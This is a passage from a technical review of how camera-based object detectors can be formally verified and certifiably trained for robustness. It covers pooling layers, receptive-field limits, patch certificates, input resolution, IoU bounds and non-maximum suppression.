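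A better verifier can be used on an existing network without retraining it or losing accuracy. But the CAPM verifier accepts only a fixed sequence of layers without residual connections, and Bai and colleagues tested it only on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Much stronger evidence supports replacing max pooling in a detector that must be verified now.

### What a changed design gives up

A manufacturer that wants the proof for average pooling has to train the new network, repeat the road tests, and replace the network in production. Existing weights pretrained on large image collections will also fit the new layers poorly, so the manufacturer may have to repeat the pretraining too.

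Average pooling could also make small objects harder to detect. If one cell in a 2×2 window has a value of 1 and the other three have 0, max pooling outputs 1 and average pooling outputs 0.25. After three such layers, if nothing else nearby responds, the max-pooled value is still 1 but the average-pooled value is 1/64. Training can compensate with larger weights, but these also widen intervals. The runway comparison barely tests this, because Brückner and colleagues cropped the images so that the runway was at least 10 pixels in size. A distant pedestrian or traffic light may be smaller than that after an engineer has shrunk the camera image for verification. Before accepting average pooling, a vehicle manufacturer should measure the drop in accuracy separately for small objects, since an overall mAP can hide it.

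Replacing other layers could lower accuracy more. Avoiding SiLU, attention and anchor-free heads largely means going back to designs like YOLOv3, from 2018. The 0.77 points lost by changing the pooling don't include any accuracy lost this way, because both versions in the comparison were already old designs.

Verifiers also improve, so a layer that is impractical to verify today may be practical to verify by the time a vehicle reaches production. Engineers may prefer changes that are easy to reverse and have other benefits. One candidate is replacing a pooling layer with a strided convolution, which also reduces the computation needed in the vehicle. Engineers could instead keep max pooling and train the network so that one value in each window is clearly the largest. The maximum of two inputs can be written using a ReLU of their difference, so the ReLU stability loss could be applied to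 these differences.

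## Limiting the receptive field and the input resolution

Even if every layer is easy to bound, a proof about a full camera image involves millions of input values. Smaller receptive fields and lower resolutions both reduce that number.

### Calculating the receptive field

In a stack of convolutional and pooling layers, the receptive field of each output is a square whose width in pixels is

r = 1 + Σ (kᵢ − 1) · (s₁ · s₂ · … · sᵢ₋₁),

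where kᵢ is the width of the kernel in layer i, meaning the small square of positions that the layer combines, and sᵢ is the layer's stride. For the first layer, the product of earlier strides is 1. Four 3×3 layers with strides of 2, 2, 1 and 1 add 2, 4, 8 and 8 pixels, so r = 23. One output then depends on 23 × 23 × 3 = 1,587 colour values. A colour image of 1024×2048 pixels has 6,291,456 values, almost 4,000 times as many.

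A kernel widens the receptive field more if it comes after strided layers. *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Metzen and Yatsura, 2021) lists a network in which changing one late kernel from 1×1 to 3×3, after a total stride of 4, widens the field from 17 to 25 pixels. The same change in an earlier layer, after a total stride of 2, adds 4 pixels. At a total stride of 32, as in the coarser of YOLOv3-tiny's two output heads, a single 3×3 layer adds 64 pixels. Deep networks therefore tend to have very large receptive fields. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) gives 483 pixels for ResNet-50, a common classifier whose input is usually only 224 pixels wide.

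### Verifying one output on a crop

An output depends only on the pixels in its receptive field. A verifier therefore needs only a crop of 23×23 pixels, plus any padding the network adds at the edge of the image, to prove a property of one output of the four-layer network. The layers turn this crop into maps of 11×11, 5×5, 3×3 and 1×1 positions, a total of 156 positions per channel, compared with 917,504 for the full image. With 32 channels in every layer, the crop has about 5,000 ReLUs, roughly as many as the digit classifier in the 2018 stability experiments.

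Separate proofs for every pixel can be combined into a proof about a whole segmentation mask. A company can verify the crops on many machines, and a timeout on one crop does not affect the proofs for the others.

Cropping saves memory and time, but it does not by itself tighten the bounds. IBP computes a neuron's interval only from the neurons that feed into it, and CROWN's linear formulas give every pixel outside the receptive field a weight of zero. Both methods would therefore compute the same bounds on the full image if it fitted into memory. Cropping still helps branch and bound, because each case takes less computation, so the verifier can examine more cases before the time limit.

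Neighbouring crops overlap, so verifying every output separately repeats a lot of work. The full image needs 7 positions per channel for each output, while separate crops need 156. It would make more sense to bound large tiles first and use small crops only for the outputs still undecided. For example, a 51×51-pixel tile covers 64 outputs and needs about 15 positions for each.

Properties that compare outputs from different parts of the image are harder to split into separate proofs. Box stability is one, because it concerns the highest-scoring box. Suppose a brightness change b, between −0.1 and 0.1, gives the correct box a score of 2 + b and a false box a score of 1.9 + b. The correct box's score is always 0.1 higher. But separate proofs show only that it is at least 1.9 and that the false box's score is at most 2.0, so the verifier cannot decide which is higher. Under white noise, bounding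 the scores separately loses no precision if the two receptive fields don't overlap, because their pixels vary independently.

### Layers that break locality

The crop argument fails if any layer connects an output to the whole image. Fully connected layers do this, and the runway detector of Cohen and colleagues ends with three of them. Global pooling does it too, by averaging a feature map over all positions. Many segmentation networks contain an image-level context module, which summarises the whole scene and adds the summary back at every position. Attention has the same effect. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *PatchCURE* that every layer of a vision transformer can have a receptive field as large as the image.

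A global average does less harm if it is the last step. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduces BagNet, which replaces many of ResNet-50's 3×3 kernels with 1×1 kernels to limit the receptive field to 9, 17 or 33 pixels. BagNet computes class scores at every position and then averages them. Each local score depends only on a small square of the image, so a verifier can bound it on a crop, and the final average is linear.

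Brendel and Bethge designed BagNet so that its decisions would be easy to explain, and its accuracy surprised them. Its top-five accuracy on ImageNet was 80.5% with a receptive field of 17 pixels and 87.6% with 33 pixels. BagNet processed 155 images per second, compared with 570 for ResNet-50, because it shrinks its feature maps less. Xiang and colleagues later measured almost equal times for the two networks, about 12 milliseconds per image, so the slowdown seems to depend on the set-up.

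### Certificates against a patch

A small receptive field also helps with alterations that affect only one part of the image, such as a sticker on a road sign or a small opaque speck of dirt on the lens. For these, the perturbation set can contain every image in which one p×p-pixel square, anywhere in the image, takes arbitrary colours. Intervals that cover every possible colour would make IBP's bounds very loose. With a small receptive field, a program can instead count the outputs that the square can affect.

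If the receptive fields of neighbouring outputs lie s pixels apart, the patch reaches at most

⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉

outputs per side. For p = 32 and s = 4, that is 14 per side if r = 23 and 129 per side if r = 483. A 1024×2048 image gives a map of 256×512 outputs at this stride, so the patch reaches 0.15% of them with the small field and 12.7% with the large one.

Limiting the number of outputs that a patch can affect is not enough, because one very large local score can still dominate an average. For each class, PatchGuard therefore sets negative scores to zero and deletes the window with the highest total score, using a window as large as the area that a patch can reach. If a patch adds a lot of evidence for a wrong class, PatchGuard deletes that evidence, so the class's remaining score can never exceed its score outside the patch.

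The correct class can lose its score from two windows, one to the patch and one to the deletion. If its total score is 100 and no window contributes more than 10, at least 80 remains. The prediction then cannot change if every wrong class scores less than 80 outside the patch. The program repeats this check for every patch position.

In Metzen and Yatsura's method, BagCert, each output votes yes or no for every class, so it adds at most one vote to any class. A prediction is certified if the correct class would still win when every output within reach of the patch supports a wrong class. Their ImageNet network has 56×56 outputs, of which a 32-pixel patch can reach 144. If the correct class leads by 250 votes and no window of 144 outputs contributes more than 100 to that lead, the outputs beyond the patch's reach give it a lead of at least 150. This exceeds the 144 votes the patch can give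 a wrong class, so the prediction is certified. A simpler test, which requires a total lead of more than 288, would not certify it. The sharper test raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 18.9% to 22.9%.

Both certificates hold whatever the network's weights are, because they depend only on which outputs a patch can affect. They are fast because they need no bound propagation. BagCert certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in 43 seconds, while complete verification against noise can take longer for a single image.

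| Method | Receptive field | Test images | Patch area | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard | 9×9 | ImageNette | 2% | 91.8% | 82.8% |
| PatchGuard | 17×17 | ImageNette | 2% | 95.0% | 86.7% |
| PatchGuard | 33×33 | ImageNette | 2% | 96.3% | 86.0% |
| PatchGuard | 17×17 | ImageNet | 2% | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| PatchGuard | 17×17 | CIFAR-10, enlarged | 2.4% | 83.9% | 47.3% |
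| BagCert | 7×7 | CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 86% | 60% |
| IBP | Whole image | CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 47.8% | 30.3% |

ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 99.6% accuracy on ImageNette, 76.1% on ImageNet and 97.0% on CIFAR-10. The ImageNette rows show that a smaller receptive field does not always increase certified accuracy. Reducing it from 17 to 9 pixels lets a patch affect fewer outputs but makes each output less accurate, and the second effect is larger.

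The receptive field must also suit the size of the objects. Xiang and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 192 pixels for BagNet, so a 17-pixel field was less than 3 original pixels wide. This may explain much of the gap to BagCert. On ImageNet, the later version of PatchGuard in the table has a certified accuracy of 26.0%, higher than Metzen and Yatsura's 22.9%, although they claim a higher certified accuracy than PatchGuard.

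### Guarding a road-scene detector

*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) applies the same idea to object detection. It runs a BagNet with a 33-pixel receptive field alongside an unmodified detector such as YOLOv4. The BagNet marks positions where it detects an object of any class. If it marks a cluster of positions that none of YOLOv4's boxes covers, the system raises an alert. If YOLOv4 detects an object that the BagNet misses, the system accepts the box, so the BagNet's poor accuracy hardly affects normal operation.

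One of their three datasets was KITTI, a set of road scenes, with all road users grouped into cars, pedestrians and cyclists. Adding the guard lowered YOLOv4's average precision from 93.1% to 92.4%. They then counted the objects for which the system provably detects at least part of the object or raises an alert, whatever a 32×32-pixel patch contains. With YOLOv4 set to find 80% of all objects, this guarantee held for 30.6% of objects when the patch was far from the object, 10.9% when it was close and 2.1% when it was on the object.

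A better detector would barely raise these figures. With a hypothetical detector that makes no mistakes on clean images, they were 32.0%, 11.1% and 2.1%, so BagNet is the limiting part. Xiang and Mittal shrank the images to 224×740 pixels, which gave BagNet a map only 24 positions high, and the patch can affect 8 of these. The system also ignores clusters of fewer than 24 positions, which probably excludes many distant road users.

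The guarantee is also much weaker than box stability. It does not cover the class or the exact position of the box, and it allows the system to raise an alert instead of detecting the object. False alerts occurred on 1.7% of clean images. If they were independent, a camera taking ten images per second would produce about ten false alerts a minute, and the vehicle would need a safe response to each. Consecutive images are similar, so false alerts would probably be less frequent but last longer.

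### Patch certificates since then

Most later methods keep a large receptive field and mask parts of the image instead. PatchCleanser, the best known, classifies many copies of an image with different areas masked. If the masks are large enough, one of them hides the whole patch. According to Xiang and colleagues, PatchCleanser lowers accuracy on ImageNet by only about 1 point, but such methods need 10 to 100 times as much computation as an ordinary classifier.

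PatchCURE combines the two approaches. Its first layers have a small receptive field and run once. It then masks the resulting features and runs only the remaining layers repeatedly. The fastest versions run about as fast as an ordinary vision transformer and certify over 18 percentage points more ImageNet images than earlier fast methods. Changing the layer where masking begins trades accuracy against speed.

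Recent research still focuses mainly on classifiers. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) certifies that the correct label stays among the k highest-scoring ones. It also notes that methods that only guarantee a warning must often use a fallback system. DetectorGuard has the same problem. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) presents HiCert, which combines certification with attack detection. *MRCert* (2026) uses masks to certify images that may already contain a patch.

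*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) uses bound propagation. In one test, a triangular patch of sunlight fell on a German stop sign, and each pixel in the patch could have any brightness between its original value and white. The program, PREMAP2, splits this set of possible images into parts and proves the prediction for more and more of them. The target is 90% of the set's volume. The remaining 10% could still contain a failure, so reaching the target would not prove robustness.

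None of these methods is a detector with a small receptive field. DetectorGuard still seems to be the closest example for road scenes.

### Lowering the resolution

A lower resolution also makes verification easier when each output depends on the whole image. Besides the 64×64 model from the pooling comparison, Brückner and colleagues trained a YOLOv3-tiny with average pooling on 128×128-pixel runway images. For each model, the table gives the number of images proved robust, out of 50, and the average time per image.

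| | 64×64 pixels | 128×128 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| mAP, IoU thresholds 0.5 to 0.95 | 40.90% | 71.24% |
| mAP, IoU threshold 0.5 | 86.59% | 98.78% |
| Brightness change of 0.1 | 50 proved, 20 s | 50 proved, 191 s |
| Brightness change of 0.3 | 50 proved, 56 s | 42 proved, 381 s |
| Brightness change of 1.0 | 28 proved, 104 s | 12 proved, 304 s |
| Training epochs | 400 | 2,000 |
| Weight decay | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ |

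At a brightness change of 0.1, quadrupling the number of pixels made verification 9.3 times slower. If every further doubling of width and height had the same effect, a 256×256 image would take about half an hour to verify and a 1024×1024 image nearly two days. These are rough extrapolations from two models, and verification might run out of memory first.

The higher resolution mainly improves box positions. The smaller model is about 12 points behind at an IoU threshold of 0.5, but 30 points behind when stricter thresholds count too. Box stability at t = 0.5 requires only the looser overlap, so a proof for the smaller model can succeed even though its boxes are often imprecise. A vehicle that estimates a pedestrian's distance from the lower edge of the box may need more precision.

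No verification run timed out, so each image that the verifier did not prove robust had a counterexample. The larger model is therefore less robust to strong brightness changes, not just harder to verify. But some of the differences in accuracy, robustness and time may come from the training instead of the resolution. The smaller model trained for a fifth as many epochs, with ten times the weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The higher weight decay probably made it more robust and tightened its bounds.

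In segmentation, *CAM-Seg* (2025) compares inputs of 256, 512 and 768 pixels per side. Accuracy rose with each increase in resolution, particularly for small and medium-sized objects.

### What a small receptive field misses

A small receptive field causes the most trouble with nearby objects. In an image from a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall is 68 pixels tall at 50 metres and 340 at 10 metres. A 23-pixel field covers a third of the person's height at 50 metres. At 10 metres it covers about 12 centimetres, perhaps part of a coat. The whole person fits into the field only beyond about 150 metres.

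A network with small receptive fields can still classify an object correctly by combining many local predictions, but an output cannot place a box accurately if its receptive field doesn't reach the object's edges. DetectorGuard avoids this problem by using YOLOv4 to predict the boxes, without any guarantee for their position. Small receptive fields therefore suit segmentation, or a map of occupied areas, better than box coordinates.

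Local votes also leave out how the parts of an object fit together. Brendel and Bethge explain that, for a network like BagNet, five unconnected wheels would count as stronger evidence for a bicycle than a normal photograph of one. BagNet also recognised the tench, a fish, partly by the fingers of the anglers holding it. On the road, only the surroundings would show whether a person on the side of a bus is part of an advertisement.

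Experiments with segmentation networks confirm that context helps, but also that the benefit can level off:

- On Cityscapes, a set of street images, *Feature Pyramid Encoding Network for Real-time Semantic Segmentation* (2019) reports better accuracy as more blocks widened the field, but little gain from increasing their number from 9 to 11.
- On the same dataset, *FoR-Net* (2026) spreads out the weights of a 7×7 kernel so that it covers a larger area, and finds that accuracy rises consistently. It also finds small fields better suited to object boundaries.
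- *Light-Weight RefineNet for Real-Time Semantic Segmentation* (2018) removes many 3×3 kernels but keeps the pooling blocks that gather context. These blocks accounted for most of the accuracy in its tests on everyday photographs.
- For blood vessels in medical images, *Investigating the Visual Cues of CNNs for Vascular Segmentation* (2026) finds almost no improvement beyond an average kernel width of about 3. The networks made little use of the extra area.

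The last result is for blood vessels, which are thin, so it may not apply to large objects such as lorries. The street-scene experiments compare receptive fields that are already fairly wide, so they provide little evidence of how much accuracy a 23-pixel field would lose.

Classifiers give a better idea of how much accuracy is lost by limiting the receptive field. On ImageNet, a BagNet with a 17-pixel receptive field had a standard accuracy of 56.5%, about 20 points below ResNet-50. On the ten ImageNette classes, it was less than 4 points behind. A driving network needs only a few broad classes, which suggests a loss closer to 4 points than 20, but road users are often much smaller in the image than the objects in these photographs, which could make the loss larger.

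Partly hidden road users could favour either a small or a large receptive field. A local score with a small field can respond to a visible leg without being influenced by the parked car that hides the rest of the person. In a test by Xiang and colleagues, removing an 8×8 window from BagNet's 26×26 local scores lowered average accuracy on ImageNette only from 95.9% to 95.7%. But if only the top of a child's head shows above a bonnet, the decision depends on a few local scores, and the network may need context to recognise the head. There seem to be no published measurements of how the receptive field's effect on detection varies with distance or with the share of the object that is hidden.

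A designer could recover some context by running a small-field network at two resolutions. Shrinking a 1024×2048 image by a factor of 16 gives 64×128 pixels. The person 10 metres away is then 21 pixels tall and fits in a 23-pixel field. The full-resolution network would handle distant objects. Shrinking by average pooling adds no looseness to linear bounds. In the small image, each output still depends on only 1,587 values, though each value is now the average of 256 camera pixels. The vehicle could treat an area as occupied if either network reports an object there, so a proof for either one would rule out a miss. This rule would also combine the false alarms of both networks.

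## Applying certified training to object detectors

Certified training of a detector needs an upper bound on how badly the network could score, place and select its boxes for any input in the perturbation set. Certified training methods for classifiers provide a bound for the scores, and detector verifiers provide one for the boxes. No published experiment seems to have trained a network with both bounds, so it is unknown how well a full loss that combines them would work in training.

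### Scores and raw box values

SSD, YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 start from anchors, which are preset boxes at regular positions in the image. For each anchor, the network outputs logits for the classes and the confidence score, plus four offsets that shift and resize the anchor into a predicted box. The YOLOv3-tiny models of Brückner and colleagues have three anchors at every position of two grids, which gives 60 candidate boxes for a 64×64-pixel image and 240 for a 128×128-pixel one.

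Interval bound propagation (IBP) bounds a detector's outputs the same way it bounds a classifier's logits. The bounds are differentiable almost everywhere, but they are very loose unless training has tightened them.

De Palma gives two conditions under which worst-case margins yield a valid bound on a classification loss: the loss must rise with every wrong-class logit, and it must stay the same if all logits rise by the same amount. SSD's cross-entropy meets both. YOLOv3 passes each score through a separate sigmoid, so its loss fails the second condition. The loss can still be bounded using the interval for each logit, because it either only rises or only falls as that logit increases. The worst case is the lower end of the interval for an anchor that should report an object, and the upper end for an anchor over background. For given intervals, this bound is exact.

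Background anchors may dominate this loss. Suppose one of 60 anchors covers the object and has a confidence logit in [−1, 3], while the other 59 have logits in [−5, −1]. The worst-case loss is 1.3 for the object and 18.5 for the background, compared with 0.3 and 2.9 at the centres of the intervals. The easiest way to lower the total is to reduce every score, which would make the network miss objects. Ordinary detector training corrects the same imbalance by giving background less weight, but those weights would need retuning for the worst-case loss. If an image contains several objects, more of its anchors should report a detection.

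### From offsets to a box

The detector next converts the offsets into a centre and a size. Let o be the offset for the horizontal centre and q the offset for the width. Brückner and colleagues list these formulas:

- SSD: centre = p + v₁·a·o, width = a·exp(v₂·q)
- YOLOv2: centre = s·(σ(o) + p), width = s·a·exp(q)
- YOLOv3: centre = s·(2σ(o) − 0.5 + p), width = s·a·(2σ(q))²

Here σ is the sigmoid, p is the anchor's position, a is its width, s is the size of a grid cell in pixels, and v₁ and v₂ are fixed constants. The vertical direction works the same way.

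All these functions are smooth and give exact ranges for the centre and width, but wide intervals affect them differently. An offset of q = 5 multiplies the anchor's width by 148 in YOLOv2 but only by 3.9 in YOLOv3, whose formula keeps the factor below 4. Certified training starts with very wide intervals, so YOLOv3's formula may limit the box loss better. But its gradients become tiny at large offsets, and no experiment has compared the two formulas.

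The formulas also differ in how they affect small objects. In YOLOv3, an offset interval of ±0.5 around zero moves the centre by up to 3.9 pixels on a 16-pixel grid and 7.8 pixels on a 32-pixel grid, whatever the object's size. SSD multiplies the shift by the anchor's width, so the same interval moves a small box less. SSD's formula or a finer grid therefore looks easier to certify for distant road users.

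### Bounding the IoU

Cohen and colleagues compare two ways of turning intervals for a box's edges into a lower bound on its IoU with the true box. The plain version applies interval arithmetic to each operation in the IoU formula:

lower bound = i_min / (A + a_max − i_min),

where A is the area of the true box, a_max is the largest possible area of the predicted box and i_min is the smallest possible intersection. The formula printed in their paper adds the intersection in the denominator where it should subtract it. With the plus sign, even a perfect match would have an IoU of 1/3.

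The plain bound is loose because it combines the intersection of the smallest possible box with the area of the largest. For example, if the true box is 20×20 pixels and the prediction matches it on the unaltered image, but each predicted edge can move by 2 pixels, the smallest possible box is 16×16 pixels and the largest is 24×24. The plain bound is then 256/(400 + 576 − 256), or 0.36.

The optimal version gives the tightest lower bound on the IoU that is possible from the edge intervals alone. If three edges stay fixed and the fourth moves away from its true position, the IoU can only fall. The minimum must therefore occur when every edge is at one end of its interval, which leaves 16 boxes to check. In the example, the worst is the 16×16 box, with an IoU of 256/400 = 0.64.

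Cohen and colleagues' best runway results depend on the optimal IoU bound. With the plain IoU bound, the share of certified boxes fell from 97.2% to 25.0% at noise of 0.0004, and from 66.7% to 11.1% at a brightness change of 0.008. But the optimal IoU bound can't make up for loose bounds on the network, so with CROWN-IBP instead of CROWN, it certified just 8.3% of boxes at noise of 0.0004.

For training, the box loss could be 1 minus the lower bound, or max(0, t − lower bound), which is zero once the lower bound reaches the required IoU t. Both losses are continuous in the edge intervals. Their slope changes when a different box becomes the worst one, but gradient descent should handle this about as well as it handles a ReLU.

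The more serious problem is that the loss can go flat, so that small changes to the weights have no effect on it. This happens when the left edge could lie to the right of the right edge, because the box may then collapse to nothing and the lower bound on IoU is 0. Almost every box would be in this state at the start of certified training. One remedy is to begin with a worst-case version of smooth L1, SSD's usual box loss, which is quadratic for small errors in the offsets and linear for large ones. For each offset, the program would use whichever end of the interval is further from the target. This bound is exact for given intervals, and its gradient doesn't vanish when they are wide. The IoU term could gradually take over as the intervals narrow. With several objects, the program would add up the losses computed for each object and its assigned anchors.

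### Why small boxes need tighter limits

If a square box of width w matches the true box and every edge can move by d, the worst IoU is (1 − 2d/w)². The table also gives the largest movement for which each bound still proves an IoU of 0.5.

| Width of true box | Plain bound, d = 2 | Optimal bound, d = 2 | Largest d, plain | Largest d, optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.6 pixels | 1.5 pixels |
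| 20 pixels | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.3 pixels | 2.9 pixels |
| 40 pixels | 0.58 | 0.81 | 2.6 pixels | 5.9 pixels |
| 80 pixels | 0.75 | 0.90 | 5.2 pixels | 11.7 pixels |

At every box size, the optimal bound allows about 2.3 times as much movement as the plain one. Both limits shrink in proportion to the box, and they shrink further if the prediction is already slightly inaccurate on the unaltered image.

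The runways in Cohen and colleagues' tests cover 70 to 706 pixels of a 256×256 image, if the sizes they give are areas. Each edge of a square box can move by 1.2 pixels if the box covers 70 pixels, and by 3.9 pixels if it covers 706. This fits their finding that the detector was unstable far from the runway.

For the driving camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall and 0.6 metres wide measures 24×68 pixels at 50 metres. If every edge of the box can move by 2 pixels, the worst IoU is 0.78. At 150 metres, the person measures about 8×23 pixels and the worst IoU is 0.41. If the image's resolution were halved before detection, the same 2-pixel movement would give a worst IoU of 0.41 at 75 metres.

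An IoU loss would give small boxes more weight without an explicit weighting term. When each edge can already move by 2 pixels, another 0.1 pixel of movement lowers the worst-case IoU by about 0.024 for a 10-pixel box and 0.009 for a 40-pixel box. But the loss also goes flat sooner for small boxes. A 10-pixel box can shrink to nothing once each edge can move by 5 pixels, so distant objects, which have small boxes, might get no useful gradient for much of the training.

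Cohen and colleagues ask from what distance a detector should be stable and what IoU threshold it should meet. A manufacturer could require a lower IoU for distant pedestrians, since knowing that someone is there may matter more than an exact box. The proof would then guarantee less about where those pedestrians are.

### IoUCert's change of coordinates

The optimal IoU bound is exact only if each edge can move independently. Anchor-based detectors predict a box's centre and width, so its left and right edges move together. Brückner and colleagues' IoUCert accounts for this.

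Let z₀ be the left edge of a box and z₂ the right edge. Limits on the centre and width are then limits on (z₀ + z₂)/2 and z₂ − z₀. IoUCert keeps these as constraints and searches for the smallest and largest IoU among the boxes that satisfy them. The constraints describe a tilted rectangle in the plane of z₀ and z₂, whereas separate intervals for each edge describe the larger upright square around it.

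In the earlier example, the centre lay in [48, 52] and the width in [18, 22], which put the left edge in [37, 43] and the right edge in [57, 63]. These two edge intervals define an upright square of area 36 in the plane of left and right edges, but the boxes the network could produce cover an area of only 16. Suppose the same limits apply vertically and the true box runs from 40 to 60 in both directions. Using only the edge intervals, the worst IoU is that of a 14×14 box, 196/400 = 0.49, which fails a threshold of 0.5. Using the limits on centre and width, the worst box is 18 pixels wide and high and 2 pixels off-centre in both directions. Its IoU is 289/435, or 0.66, so the same network output passes.

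IoUCert checks 13 points for each direction, or 169 combinations. These points include corners of the tilted rectangle and points where an edge of the predicted box lines up with an edge of the true one. A training loss needs only the lower bound, for which 16 combinations of extreme centres and sizes are enough. With the top and bottom edges fixed, the pairs of left and right edges that give at least a certain IoU form a convex set, so the worst pair is always at a corner. The same holds in the vertical direction. The resulting loss is again continuous, and computing it takes far less time than bounding the network.

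On average, the IoU ranges that IoUCert computed for SSD were less than half as wide as those from edge intervals. The tighter ranges hardly affected complete verification. On SSD and YOLOv2, the verifier explored at most 14% fewer branches, and average time changed by at most about 5% in either direction. Branch and bound apparently resolves most of the looseness anyway. Interval training doesn't branch, so a tighter IoU bound should matter more there, though nobody has tested this.

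### Choosing the top box

Each candidate box has a score interval, and these intervals may not determine which box scores highest. IoUCert finds the highest lower bound on any box's score and keeps every box whose upper bound exceeds it. If every box it keeps has the right class, a sufficient score and a sufficient worst-case IoU, IoUCert has proved the image robust.

Suppose box A has a score in [0.7, 0.8] and a worst IoU of 0.64, B has a score in [0.5, 0.9] and a worst IoU of 0.55, and C has a score in [0.3, 0.6] and a worst IoU of 0.1. The highest lower limit is 0.7, so A and B are candidates for the highest-scoring box and C is not. The guaranteed IoU is 0.55. It stays the same if C's upper limit rises to 0.69, but at 0.71 C becomes a candidate and the guarantee drops to 0.1.

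This jump makes the rule unsuitable as a training loss, for the same reason that CROWN's switches between lower bounds cause trouble. A smoother construction treats the choice of box like the choice of class. If l is the lower limit on the confidence logit of the anchor assigned to the object, and uᵢ is the upper limit for each unassigned anchor, the loss could be

ln(1 + Σ exp(uᵢ − l)).

If the training program assigns anchors by comparing their fixed shapes with the true boxes, the same anchors stay unassigned over the perturbation set. The loss then has no jumps, but it is stricter than necessary because some unassigned anchors may also produce good boxes.

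Comparing separate score intervals loosens the bounds further. For two anchors at the same grid position, the program can subtract their weights before applying IBP, as in classifier training. If the weights are (1, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.5) and both hidden values have a radius of 1, separate intervals give the difference a radius of 2.9, while subtracting the weights first gives 0.1. Subtracting first doesn't help for anchors at different positions, because IBP treats their hidden values as independent.

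A rule for one top box is not enough when an image contains several objects, because the detector has to keep one good box for each. Which boxes it keeps depends on non-maximum suppression (NMS).

### Non-maximum suppression and several objects

NMS deletes a box if it has already kept a higher-scoring box of the same class that overlaps it too much. Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, include NMS in a proof that an object cannot disappear. Given ranges for all network outputs, they look for a box that meets two conditions:

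- Over the whole range, it has the right class, a score above the detection threshold and a sufficient IoU with the true box.
- No badly placed box of the same class could score at least as high and overlap it enough to delete it.

A well-placed box may delete another, since the object is still detected. If at least one box meets both conditions, the object remains detected for every output in the range.

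Liu and colleagues check these conditions with a commercial solver for problems with binary variables and quadratic constraints. Running the solver at every training step would be very slow, and deletion provides no useful gradient because a box is either deleted or kept. One possible alternative is to apply the top-box loss to each object separately, counting only anchors close enough to produce a box that could delete the correct one. This would lower the scores of badly placed boxes near an object without comparing every box in the image.

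People standing close together would remain hard to certify. For example, two pedestrians might have boxes that are 20 pixels wide and equally tall, with one shifted sideways by 9 pixels. Their IoU is 11/29, or 0.38, which is below the deletion threshold of 0.45 that Liu and colleagues use, so the detector keeps both boxes. If every vertical edge can move by 2 pixels, the IoU can reach 15/25, or 0.6, and the detector may lose one of the pedestrians. To rule this out, training would have to limit each edge's movement to 0.7 pixels. If the true boxes overlap by more than 0.45, even a perfect detector loses one, and only a different deletion rule would help.

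### What has actually been trained

Cohen and colleagues trained both networks in the ordinary way and verified them afterwards. One finds a handwritten digit placed at random on a black 90×90-pixel image, and the other finds runways. The researchers selected 40 images for each task, so one box changes the result by two or three percentage points.

When discussing the distant runways, the paper says that its IoU bound integrates seamlessly into certified training and could help correct the instability, but its conclusion calls certified training for object detection an open question. The conclusion seems more accurate, since fitting the bound into a loss is easy but training a useful detector on it may not be. The paper's runway network would be a good first test because it outputs the four edges of a single box, so it needs no anchors, conversion formulas or NMS. An IBP loss would roughly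 triple the computation of an ordinary training step.

TinyYOLO, the cut-down YOLOv2 from the verification competitions, comes closer to certified training because it was trained on attacked images with a penalty on large weights. But the loss described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) contained no bound over the perturbation set. Brückner and colleagues tested whether the same network's top box keeps its class, score and position, a harder property than the competition's.

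They trained their own SSD and YOLOv3-tiny, both with average pooling, using standard methods. These two networks detect runways in 128×128-pixel images, and TinyYOLO detects everyday objects in photographs. The table gives how many of 50 images were proved robust and how many had a counterexample.

| Change to the image | SSD | TinyYOLO | YOLOv3-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, 0.05 | 45 / 5 | 50 / 0 | 50 / 0 |
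| Brightness, 0.3 | 9 / 41 | 28 / 22 | 42 / 8 |
| Brightness, 0.5 | 0 / 47 | 4 / 46 | 40 / 10 |
| Contrast, 0.1 | 42 / 8 | 50 / 0 | 50 / 0 |
| Contrast, 0.3 | 30 / 20 | 48 / 2 | 43 / 7 |
| Contrast, 0.5 | 14 / 36 | 36 / 14 | 40 / 10 |

Only three of these 900 runs timed out, all for SSD at a brightness change of 0.5. Loose bounds are therefore no longer the main obstacle for detectors of this size when the change has a single variable. SSD fails at a brightness change of 0.3 because it actually misses the runway or misplaces the box. Adversarial training, or training on darker and brighter images, might correct many of these errors without a certified training loss.

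Certified training would probably help most with white noise, which these tests leave out, or with combinations of several kinds of change. Judging by the classifiers, it would also reduce accuracy the most in those cases.

The title of *Towards Certified Object Detectors* (Nirala and Sarkar, 2025), a paper on runway detection with YOLO, also suggests certified training. Brückner and colleagues describe the method as a verifier that uses "branch-free IBP" and was tested on toy models without the anchors and multiple output grids of a real detector. IBP without branching would suit a training loss, but they do not say whether Nirala and Sarkar trained with it.

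### Detectors for driving data

No one seems to have published an example of certified training for a detector on a driving dataset, with either camera images or lidar scans. The nearest work is *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026), which limits the Lipschitz constant of a version of SSD and trains it on everyday photographs, runway images and the road scenes of KITTI.

In LipSSD, almost no layer before the output heads can increase the Euclidean distance between two inputs. Lébé and colleagues keep each convolution's weight matrix nearly orthogonal at every training step. They replace the ReLU with a function that sorts small groups of values, and they replace max pooling with the square root of the sum of squares in each window. One max-pooling layer with overlapping windows remains, and it can increase distances by a factor of up to 3. A setting in the classification loss controls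 the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Because of the constraint on the weights, training cannot start from a pretrained network, which may lower accuracy.

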